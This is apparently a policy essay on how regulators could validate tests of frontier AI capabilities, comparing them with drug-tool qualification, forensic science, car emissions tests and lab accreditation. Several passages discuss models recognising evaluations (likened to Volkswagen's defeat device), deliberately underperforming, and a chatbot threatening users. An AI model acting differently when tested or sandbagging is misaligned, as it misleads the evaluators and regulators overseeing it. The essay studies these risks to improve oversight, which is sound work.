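FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* lists 21 tools that the agency qualified between October 2017 and February 2026, fewer than three a year. Its programmes for drug development are slower. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Hurry Up and Wait* that only eight of 61 accepted projects on biomarkers (measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effects) had reached qualification by July 2025, none of them after 2018. Developers took a median of 32 months just to prepare a plan for collecting the evidence.

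The plans took longest for surrogate endpoints, which stand in for an outcome such as survival. The median was 47 months, though it comes from only four projects. None of these endpoints has yet qualified. They may be the most relevant precedent for AI, because a benchmark that stands in for the risk of a biological attack is also a surrogate.

In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) examined 86 measures of how patients feel and function. The FDA had qualified seven by October 2024, after six years on average, and had used only three of them to assess medicines. The team includes employees of Genentech, a drug company that would benefit from a faster process.

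The FDA qualified one of the three, a questionnaire for heart patients, for use with devices in 2017 and with drugs in 2020, but it had been considering the questionnaire's results in drug assessments since 2003. Companies don't have to justify a qualified tool every time they use it, but they can use an unqualified tool if they justify it.

### Bite marks and fingerprints in court

Forensic examiners used some methods for decades before anyone properly measured how often they were wrong. DNA analysis then cleared hundreds of people whom courts had convicted, many of them partly on faulty forensic testimony. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), from the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, set two scientific conditions for methods that match evidence to a source:

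- **Foundational validity:** studies have shown that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit its intended use.
- **Validity as applied:** the examiner is able to use the method reliably, did so in this case, and does not overstate what the result means.

If a method depends on human judgement, PCAST accepts only "black-box" studies as proof of foundational validity. In these studies, many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors. PCAST does not accept experience, professional consensus or accreditation as substitutes. By this standard, a developer's judgement that its model could not replace a weapons expert is subjective and has an unknown error rate.

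Bite-mark analysis performed badly in the few available studies. Examiners typically declared false matches more than 10% of the time and could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST thought the method was unlikely ever to become valid and advised against spending much on it.

Fingerprint analysis was judged valid, though with more errors than many jurors would expect. The best estimate of the false-match rate was 1 in 604 in an FBI study and 1 in 24 in another crime laboratory's study. A valid method can therefore have very different error rates in different studies, though flaws in the studies may explain some of the difference.

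A study's design can also hide errors. In some studies of firearms examiners, the right gun was always among the choices, so examiners could find it partly by elimination. PCAST (2017) reports that such studies understated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same weakness, because the right answer is always on the list.

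Prosecutors and the FBI objected strongly to PCAST's report. National District Attorneys Association (2016) complained that the working group included no forensic scientists and that the report did not list the literature behind its findings. The association also accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role, a charge discussed in *The National District Attorneys Association's Slam* (2016), though PCAST had left decisions about admissibility to judges. FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria, applied them inconsistently and never made clear how many studies were enough. PCAST did ask for more than one good study, but any such minimum is partly arbitrary.

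The Justice Department also claimed that PCAST had ignored many published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked for the studies and reviewed more than 400 papers suggested by its critics. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no more studies to offer. The department still declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit, and in 2021 it published a formal statement disputing the report.

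Courts changed their practice slowly. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, observed that lawyers on both sides took a long time to start using the report. Judges have mostly continued to admit fingerprint evidence, but some have limited what firearms examiners may say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have testified that bullets came from a particular gun, because the evidence supported only a weaker claim. At Steven Chaney's murder trial in Texas, a dentist put the chance that someone else had made a bite mark at "one to a million". Chaney spent 28 years in prison before the state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in 2018.

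DNA analysis had a better history, partly because a New York court refused early on, in 1989, to admit DNA evidence from a laboratory with poor procedures. Scientists then worked out reliable procedures, and analysis of DNA from a single person became forensic science's best-validated method. Fingerprint examiners also improved their evidence after a critical report in 2009, but courts had never stopped accepting their testimony.

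### Cars that recognised the test

Until 2017 the EU tested new cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, with a fixed 20-minute sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. Competent laboratories could repeat the test and get similar results, but the driving was unusually gentle and manufacturers learned to prepare cars for the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and 42% for those sold in 2015, although the test had stayed much the same.

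Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that ran its diesel cars' pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of them, a Volkswagen, emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

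Evaluation awareness could mislead AI regulators in much the same way, and may be harder to prove. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there would be no separate piece of code to find.

The European Commission had begun work on a road test in 2011 and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. The car carries portable instruments on a 90-to-120-minute drive through towns and countryside and on motorways. Traffic, weather and driving style affect the result, so the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about 1.5 times. The EU accepted a less repeatable measurement because it better reflected the pollution people breathe. It also kept a laboratory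 test but made its driving cycle more realistic.

### What accreditation checks

Laboratories in many fields seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence in testing and calibration. Accreditation covers only specific tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to analyse DNA.

A laboratory that invents or modifies a method must validate it for its intended use, but one that follows a published standard method only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. This saves a lot of duplicated work if someone has already validated the method, but if nobody has, every laboratory can meet these requirements and still run a poor test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,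 where an evaluator's skill with a method does not show that the method supports the intended claim.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to account for every significant source of uncertainty. In the government institutes' joint test of Llama 3.1, the narrow error bars on the reading scores left out the effect of different prompts. Under the standard, the institutes would have had to either fix the prompt as part of the method or include its effect in the uncertainty.

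Accredited laboratories also have to compare their results with other laboratories' where this is possible, often through proficiency testing. An organiser sends many laboratories the same sample without revealing the right answer. It commonly scores each result as

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the reference value and $\sigma$ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is usually a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for action. In the same joint test, Singapore's institute first scored Llama at 89.9% on school mathematics. With the American result of 96.4% as the reference and a $\sigma$ of two points, its $z$ would have been −3.25. That would have correctly exposed a problem with its settings. But if contamination had inflated the American score, an institute that reproduced it would have passed easily.

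Laboratories may take more care when they know they are being tested. PCAST wanted proficiency tests to be part of forensic laboratories' normal casework, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding them in AI evaluators' routine work where feasible. They also find that the criteria and institutions for accrediting AI evaluators do not exist yet.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models change much faster than the things these fields test. The skin test took about eight years to go from its main trial to an OECD guideline, while developers may replace a frontier model within months. The comparison is slightly unfair because scientists validate the test, not each chemical. A skin test from 2004 can still work on a chemical first made in 2026, since human skin has not changed.

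Researchers would probably need to revalidate an AI test often, because it may not work equally well on each new generation of models. Newer models may have seen its questions, solve nearly all of them or recognise that they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues also want any finding about a model to apply only to the version evaluators examined, with a new review after each update.

The behaviour of AI models is also open-ended. The skin test has to predict one kind of damage, and a few dozen well-chosen chemicals can represent most of those it will be used on. A general-purpose model can respond to almost any request and use whatever tools people connect to it. A regulator could copy the FDA and validate a test for one narrow use, such as detecting whether a model helps beginners grow viruses. But it would need many such tests and would still learn little about dangers none of them covered.

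Testers also lack reference samples. The skin trial used chemicals that scientists already had reason to class as corrosive or harmless. There is no set of AI models known to be able, or unable, to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and it would be unethical to find out by letting people try. Open models such as Llama 3.1 can serve as fixed samples for checking whether laboratories get the same score, but nobody knows how dangerous they are. Researchers can also train a model to hide a particular skill and see whether a test finds it. They then know the correct answer, but a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally.

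The OECD wants detailed protocols for chemical tests to be readily available to the public, which is safe because publication doesn't change how a chemical behaves. But AI testers may have to keep some tasks secret, because a model can learn from published questions, much as Volkswagen's engineers could exploit a published driving cycle.

Finally, few laboratories can repeat a test of a frontier model. Scientists can send samples of the same chemical to a dozen laboratories, but only the developer can provide a closed model before release or without its safeguards, and outside evaluators may have only days to test it. Kalkar and colleagues add that there are few qualified evaluators, and many work for developers or are hired by them. Several evaluators may therefore agree about a model because they share the same blind spots.

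## What a regulator could require of a test and of the people who run it

A regulator that wanted rules for AI tests like the OECD's for chemical tests could build on the documents that NIST, the EU and an international network of government institutes have published on how to evaluate AI models. Only the EU's has legal weight, and none of them specifies how much evidence a test needs before a regulator relies on it for a particular decision.

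### Four documents on testing

NIST released a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate models. The guidance covers setting objectives, running the tests and reporting the results.

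Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the main advice for evaluators. They should write down which ability they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only stands in for it. They should report a margin of error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. They should also consider carefully before giving a model internet access, because it might look up the answers.

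The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil-rights group, used NIST's draft guidance to test whether language models steer home buyers of different races towards different houses. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, reports that the most important decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure. Staff who read the raw results also found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The groups want NIST to recommend what evaluators should do when they find that a system causes harm. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results are increasingly used for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to cover evaluation for certification.

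The network of institutes that jointly tested Llama 3.1, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 but addresses third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its advice on standardisation is that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may need to prompt the models differently to see the best each can do.

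The network also warns evaluators not to tune prompts and settings on the questions they will use for the final score, and calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. On a 200-question benchmark, that could leave only 50 questions for the reported result, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. The network says the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage, so a regulator would do better to require a minimum number of questions for the final score than a fixed percentage.

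NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is about designing an assessment for a particular organisation. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. An organisation sets out its objectives, decides what to measure, carries out the tests and then interprets the results. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, approves of the lack of a standard list of tests. After years of assessing technology risks, he has found that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk. His point is a good one for a company choosing software, but a regulator that has to treat competing developers alike needs more uniformity than this framework provides.

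The strictest rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign it promise that their evaluations of systemic risks will have internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity and reproducibility. Signing is voluntary. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from a website that explains the AI Act, those who don't sign can use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the law.

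| | NIST AI 800-2 | International network | TEVV-Athlon | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, January 2026 | Published, July 2026 | Draft, August 2026 | Final, 2025 |
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Optional, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| What to measure | Record the ability, the use and any proxy | Define the ability precisely and justify the tasks | Start from the organisation's objectives | Test for systemic risks |
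| Contamination | Take care with internet access | Assess the risk; keeping questions private helps | Avoid optimising for one benchmark | Developers may not store outside evaluators' test data without permission |
| Elicitation | A principle of test design | Tune and test on separate questions | The organisation decides | State of the art, and at least equal to a likely attacker's |
| Repeat runs and error | Report uncertainty; weigh extra runs against cost | Run several trials; report uncertainty | The organisation decides | Results must be reproducible |
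| Interpreting results | Qualify claims | Outside its scope | The last of four stages | Results must have external validity |

NIST does not appear to have finalised either of its drafts by early December 2026. The network's document is finished, but it leaves out agents, uplift studies, expert assessments and tests of how a model tends to behave. These provide most of the evidence developers now use to decide whether a model is dangerous. The EU's list of three requirements covers more kinds of test, but the appendix containing it sets no minimum number of tasks or runs and no maximum margin of error. The list also omits construct validity, though an assessor might consider it under the other headings.

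The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. Suppose both models score 80% on the same 200 questions, and exactly one model is right on 20 of them. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 4.4 points either way, which is too large to call negligible. The Code tells developers to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, but lets them choose how wide.

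### The Validity Case

A regulator would also need to decide what should happen when the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one made. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document for this purpose, the Validity Case, which links each claim to the evidence for it and to the decisions that may rest on it. They designed it for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants and patients, and based it partly on a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court. Using it for claims about what a model can do would extend their idea.

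The institution that relies on a claim has to substantiate it. In a rule about AI capabilities, that would be the regulator if it says a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer if it says the model has not. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

- **The claim has no defensible meaning.** The institution has to reformulate or withdraw it.
- **The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak.** The institution can gather more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
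- **The evidence supports a limited use.** The institution may use the claim for that and nothing else.
- **The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails.** The institution has to stop relying on the claim and reconsider earlier decisions.

A score of 15 out of 20 on olympiad problems would be too weak as evidence that a model "reasons at expert level", but it would support a limited use, such as choosing which models to examine more closely.

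The last duty is to let the people affected by a decision challenge it. They must get reasons they can understand, and a reviewer who can examine the evidence, disregard an unsupported result and correct the decision. A developer would want this when a regulator classes its model as dangerous, as would outsiders when a regulator accepts that a model is safe, though outsiders are much less likely to get it. Executive Order 14409 provides no procedure for either kind of challenge.

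Mukundan and colleagues also sensibly propose that, when nobody can resolve a doubt, regulators check whether the same action would be justified under every credible reading of the evidence. If a regulator cannot tell whether a model solved a set of problems by reasoning or by recall, a duty to report further test results would be reasonable in both cases. An order to withdraw the model might be justified only if the model can reason about new problems.

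Nobody has yet tried the Validity Case in practice. The proposal acknowledges that a completed template is no assurance, and that researchers would have to check whether different assessors reach consistent findings. Assessors may well disagree often, because the proposal deliberately sets no universal accuracy threshold.

### A validation file for a reasoning test

A regulator could require an evaluator to complete a file based on these ideas before anyone uses a test to apply a rule. For example, a hypothetical rule might require extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a defined class of new problems in the mathematics behind encryption. A third-party evaluator with 400 such problems uses 100 to tune its prompts and tools, then reports the model's score on the other 300. The limits below are illustrative.

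| Entry | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and context of use | "This version, with these tools and this computing budget, solves at least half of such problems", for deciding whether the rule applies | "The model reasons at expert level" |
| Task sampling | A random draw from a larger pool that covers a published list of topics | Whatever problems were to hand, or many variants of a few |
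| Answer-key check | Two specialists solve each problem without seeing the answer, before any model takes the test | A second look only at problems that models got wrong |
| Contamination check | Problems written after the model's training ended, with no internet access during the test | Old public problems, with no check for memorised answers |
| Repeat runs and uncertainty | Five runs per problem, and a 95% interval entirely on one side of 50% | A single run, or an interval that includes 50% |
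| Elicitation | A score that has stopped rising with further effort, and a model without safeguards that cause refusals | One default prompt, with refusals counted as wrong answers |
| Second laboratory | New problems from the same pool, a separate harness and the same decision | The first laboratory's questions and software, run again |
| Outside outcome | Scores that predict success in real research, especially near the threshold | Scores compared only with other benchmarks |
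| Expiry date | A fixed date, plus events that end the approval early | An approval with no end |

An evaluator has to start by stating what the test is claimed to show, and lawmakers partly determine that claim through the wording of the law. NIST observes that people often claim "mathematical reasoning" when a benchmark measures accuracy at answering mathematics problems. An evaluator can avoid that mistake by making the narrower claim. But if the law refers to "expert-level reasoning" without defining it, even excellent evidence about performance on encryption problems may not show that the law applies.

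Suppose the model scores 58%. With 300 unrelated problems, the interval runs from about 52% to 64%, so this entry passes. A score of 54% would fail, because the interval would start at about 48%. A score of 58% would also fail if the problems came in groups of five close variants, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The 300 problems would then provide only as much information as 100 unrelated ones, and the interval would run from 48% to 68%. Statistical models like those in NIST AI 800-3 might narrow these intervals somewhat.

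Answer-key errors that lower scores could weaken the case for exempting a model without weakening the case for including one. If the key is wrong on nine problems and the model solved all nine, its score is three points too low. Correcting the score would not change the result for a model at 58%. But a model at 44% has an interval that ends just below 50%, and three more points would push the upper end past the threshold.

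Faulty answer keys can also distort measurements other than the score. Princeton University's comment on the NIST draft describes agents that had to state how confident they were in their work. When the researchers removed customer-service tasks with known marking errors, almost all the agents proved better at judging their own success than they had seemed. Some had been confident and right but were marked wrong.

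Contamination usually raises a score, so it mainly casts doubt on a finding that a model is above the threshold. An evaluator might check for it by comparing the model's scores on 300 old problems and 300 new ones of equal difficulty. At scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so this comparison would miss a moderate amount of memorisation. New problems are therefore a better safeguard than a statistical check on old ones, although they cost more.

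Poor elicitation can instead make a model look less capable than it is, so it mainly threatens the conclusion that a model falls short. The EU Code requires evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. This is a good standard for tests of misuse by novices, but it is much harder to meet when the likely attacker is a foreign intelligence agency, which may have better mathematicians than the evaluator and will not share its methods. A model might also underperform deliberately. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a file as proof that one model can solve these problems but refuse to accept a similar file as proof that another can't.

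If a second laboratory repeats the test, the two laboratories would need to agree beforehand to combine their results, or someone could choose the method that gives the preferred answer. Suppose the second laboratory draws 300 new problems from the pool and gets 53%. Chance alone could easily explain the five-point gap, but the second interval, from about 47% to 59%, includes the threshold. The combined result for all 600 problems is 55.5%, with an interval from 51.5% to 59.5%, which is above the threshold, so the model is covered. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 could help to show that both laboratories are competent, but it would not replace the second measurement.

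The comparison with an outside outcome is the hardest entry to complete. Cryptographers often study deliberately weakened ciphers, so the evaluator could ask several models to attack unpublished ones and see whether the models that scored higher on the encryption test do better. Finding enough models is a problem. With only eight, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. The evaluator would also have to show that the encryption test predicts success better than an ordinary mathematics benchmark does, since a generally capable model will tend to do well on both.

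Skipping this comparison can be a serious mistake. Mukundan and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Chatbots performed strongly when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. If the outside comparison in the encryption file is missing or inconclusive, the test could still have a limited use. For example, a high score could oblige the developer to allow a closer examination by cryptographers, but not trigger restrictions by itself.

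The file needs two expiry dates, because a test and a finding can go out of date separately. A finding about one version of a model expires when the developer changes the model or connects it to powerful new tools. The test may need revalidation when its questions leak or when the best models solve nearly all of them. NFHA encountered another possible trigger in its housing study, which used a language model as the grader. If the grader's developer withdraws that model, the evaluator has to replace it and check that the scores still mean the same thing. The rule should also state what applies to a model while an evaluator updates the file, or a developer could escape the safeguards by releasing a new version.

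Adding the nine entries into a total would be a bad idea. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging away a serious weakness, and eight excellent entries could not make up for an answer key that is wrong half the time.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses

A developer can often decline a test it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations typically happen because a frontier company opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. An evaluator who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Some evaluators don't accept payment from developers, but they still need access, which the developer can refuse next time.

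A developer that chooses which test results to publish can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model's true success rate on the encryption problems is 52%, and five evaluators each test it on 300 problems. Their results will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 3.4 percentage points below the true rate on average. If the developer publishes only that result, the model will usually appear to be below the threshold. A regulator could prevent this by having evaluators register each test before it starts and report every result to the regulator. The international network already regards preregistration as best practice, with testers agreeing on their methods and aims before they collect data.

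Kalkar and colleagues also want developers to pay evaluators through a fund rather than directly. If all large developers paid into the fund and an independent body assigned the evaluators, no developer could reward a favourable report with more work. The independent body would need protection too, because it would become the obvious target for lobbying. Kalkar and her three co-authors are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a well-funded evaluation market, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

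Recent state laws cover only part of this. In September 2026, California enacted a version of SB 813 that lets the state designate independent verification organisations but doesn't require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits.

### Qualifications, access and time

The EU Code contains the most detailed rules on evaluators' qualifications. A team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is testing for. Evidence can include a doctorate or equivalent research record, a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. Outside evaluators must also protect confidential information and have suitable security. These conditions could exclude careless amateurs, but meeting them does not show that an evaluator's method works. The list of qualifications for outside evaluators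 also does not cover who pays them.

The Code calls for extensive access. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model's written reasoning and internal activity, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and information about training data and earlier results. They should also get enough computing power to repeat their runs, and engineers to fix software faults that might make the model look less capable than it is.

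The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Evaluators have recently had less. METR had ten business days for its tests of Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio submitted its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 business days after it got access. A regulator could make 20 business days the minimum for any test in a validation file, with more for new methods. An uplift study takes far longer than 20 days, so evaluators would have to rely on earlier trials for that evidence.

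The duty to use outside evaluators has a large exception. If a developer searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator, it can proceed without one, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, developers might be able to use this exception often. A regulator could narrow it by keeping its own list of available evaluators.

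### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and access to models before deployment. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice.

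Embedding evaluators inside the company could solve some problems that better benchmarks would not. An embedded evaluator might see which tests the developer ran and chose not to publish, examine a model's internal activity, and follow a model through training instead of first testing it a few weeks before release. METR's October study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research relied on internal evidence that an outsider could not have collected.

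The main criticism is that the companies still decide the terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten evaluators' independence, and that limits on time and information have raised doubts about the quality of their work. They fear that embedding evaluators in companies will make independent evaluation serve developers' needs at the expense of everyone else's. A hospital or employer that uses a model needs to know how it performs in that setting, but an evaluator at the developer's headquarters may never test that.

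People who share an office for months tend to adopt the same assumptions, so an embedded evaluator may also come to see a developer's test as adequate because everyone nearby does. Regular rotation would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

The right to publish is probably the best test of whether these arrangements are independent. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study show how much control a developer can keep. Companies have secrets worth protecting, including details that would help attackers. A regulator could receive the full report, let the developer request redactions on narrow grounds, and have someone else rule on disputes. An arrangement would fail the test of independence if the developer could stop an evaluator from publishing an unfavourable conclusion or from revealing that redactions were made.

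### Secret questions and open scrutiny

Freedom to publish conflicts with the need to keep test questions away from the models. AITE, a new NIST evaluation programme, uses blind test data, which models cannot see in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that this is meant to make assessment more rigorous and objective than public benchmarks allow. The programme will begin with large vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, so it will not immediately provide the kind of reasoning test a capability rule might need.

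Blind data is an effective defence against memorisation, but it does not fix most other faults in a test. The answers may still be wrong, the tasks may cover too little, and a high score may predict nothing outside the test. Secrecy also makes these faults harder for outsiders to find. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, relied on its public questions.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the contents of a secret test. A regulator outside the EU could copy the Code's ban on storing or analysing test data without the evaluator's permission, or require the developer to install the model on a computer that the evaluator controls. Developers would resist handing over the weights of their best models, and the security risks would be considerable.

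*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to release results for each question in a standard form. Other researchers could learn much more from these results than from an average score. They could see whether a model fails the same problems on every run, whether one topic accounts for most of its success, and whether the best models all miss the same question, which would suggest that its answer key is wrong. Evaluators could publish much of this without revealing the questions, by giving each one a number, a topic and a difficulty rating.

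Partial release can also reveal a bad answer key. Suppose 15 of the 300 encryption problems have wrong answers. If the evaluator publishes a random 30 after the test, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them will be faulty. Outsiders would still have to recognise the mistake, and the evaluator would have to write 30 replacements. The regulator should choose the 30, because an evaluator would be tempted to release its best work.

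When a test decides whether a rule applies, the strongest case is for keeping its questions secret while they are in use, letting an independent reviewer see all of them, and publishing them once they are retired. Questions that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network would have to stay secret for longer. The evaluator could still publish the number of questions, the error rate in the answer key and the margin of error, because a model cannot learn any answers from these figures.

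## Arguments over whether regulation should wait for validated tests

A regulator that required full validation would probably have no usable test of dangerous capabilities today, because hardly anyone has shown that scores on such tests predict what happens outside them. Regulators could wait for that evidence, act on existing tests, use weak tests only for mild measures, or base rules on something other than capability. Many people in this debate combine parts of these positions.

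### Validate first

The usual argument for waiting is that an inaccurate score can reassure people about a dangerous model or burden the developer of a harmless one. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, add the political reason that policymakers treat AI tests, many of which come from the companies that sell the models, as if they had the authority of standards. A technical standard is normally an agreed way of doing something that experts have worked out and a recognised body has approved. Most industries settle the standard first and then test whether products meet it, whereas in AI the tests come first.

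One of their examples is OpenAI, which describes itself as "creating industry-wide standards to protect children". A company that writes its own test need not consult child protection experts or parents. Since nobody has agreed which evaluations suit which purpose, a developer can also choose the ones that make its model look good.

Validation would solve only part of the problem, because a test could perfectly measure what it is meant to measure and still leave out the harm that matters most to the people affected. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations, with domain experts and the public represented in the process. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because that could give existing tests even more authority.

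They do not want regulation to wait, however. They criticise Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for telling a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes. They read this as an argument for research instead of rules, which is a little harsh. Amodei asked for the research so that a testing regime would work, and he has since called for federal safety legislation. But any company that wants to avoid regulation could use the same argument.

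*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes some clearer advocates of waiting. Martin Casado, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments. Both statements concern evidence of risk in general, not the validity of tests, but a regulator who accepted either would find it hard to restrict a model based on an unvalidated benchmark.

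The main problem with waiting is that the evidence needed to validate the tests may never be produced. Validating a test of dangerous capabilities requires access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and unpublished results. Developers control all of these and, without regulation, can refuse to share them.

### Act on imperfect tests

Casper and his co-authors argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and his co-authors also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more research.

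They add that companies have a reason not to look for problems. Lawyers commonly advise staff not to write down a product's dangers, since the documents could help an opponent in court. This incentive weakens if the law requires developers to assess their models and keep records, because courts can then compare developers' precautions. A government that waits for validated tests before requiring any testing leaves the incentive in place.

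In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious mistakes. He accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, but thinks policymakers who disregard the scores will fall back on guesswork. In his view, even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what it measured. He wants evaluators to report exactly what they did, explain what the result implies, and work within rules that set out what a developer must do about it.

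Manheim's condition about understanding the test matters because a thermometer that always reads five degrees low is useful to someone who knows about the fault but can mislead someone who doesn't. The audits of popular benchmarks found many faults that neither their creators nor their users had known about, so regulators will often be unaware of the faults in the tests they use.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue against postponing process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence. They list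 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of these at national level by February 2025.

Some developers object to the same list because they fear that information collected under mild rules will later be used to justify strict ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to persuade them.

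### Showing a capability and showing its absence

If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, the tester has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, because someone else with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of the same model.

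UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a model's results on the same tasks can depend on its token budget. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% success rate on narrow cybersecurity tasks that take a person roughly two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take 14 hours. A law with a threshold of eight hours would have covered these models only if they were tested with the larger budget.

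Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the cybersecurity suite only when given budgets of ten million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, which may explain why doubling the budget made so little difference to the weak open models in the government institutes' joint exercise. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

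A score that has stopped rising is much better evidence of a limit than one that was still climbing when the test ended, but that evidence applies only to the harness the tester used. A finding that a model lacks an ability can also go out of date without any change to the model, because computing gets cheaper and more attackers may later have the budget that only a few can afford today. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

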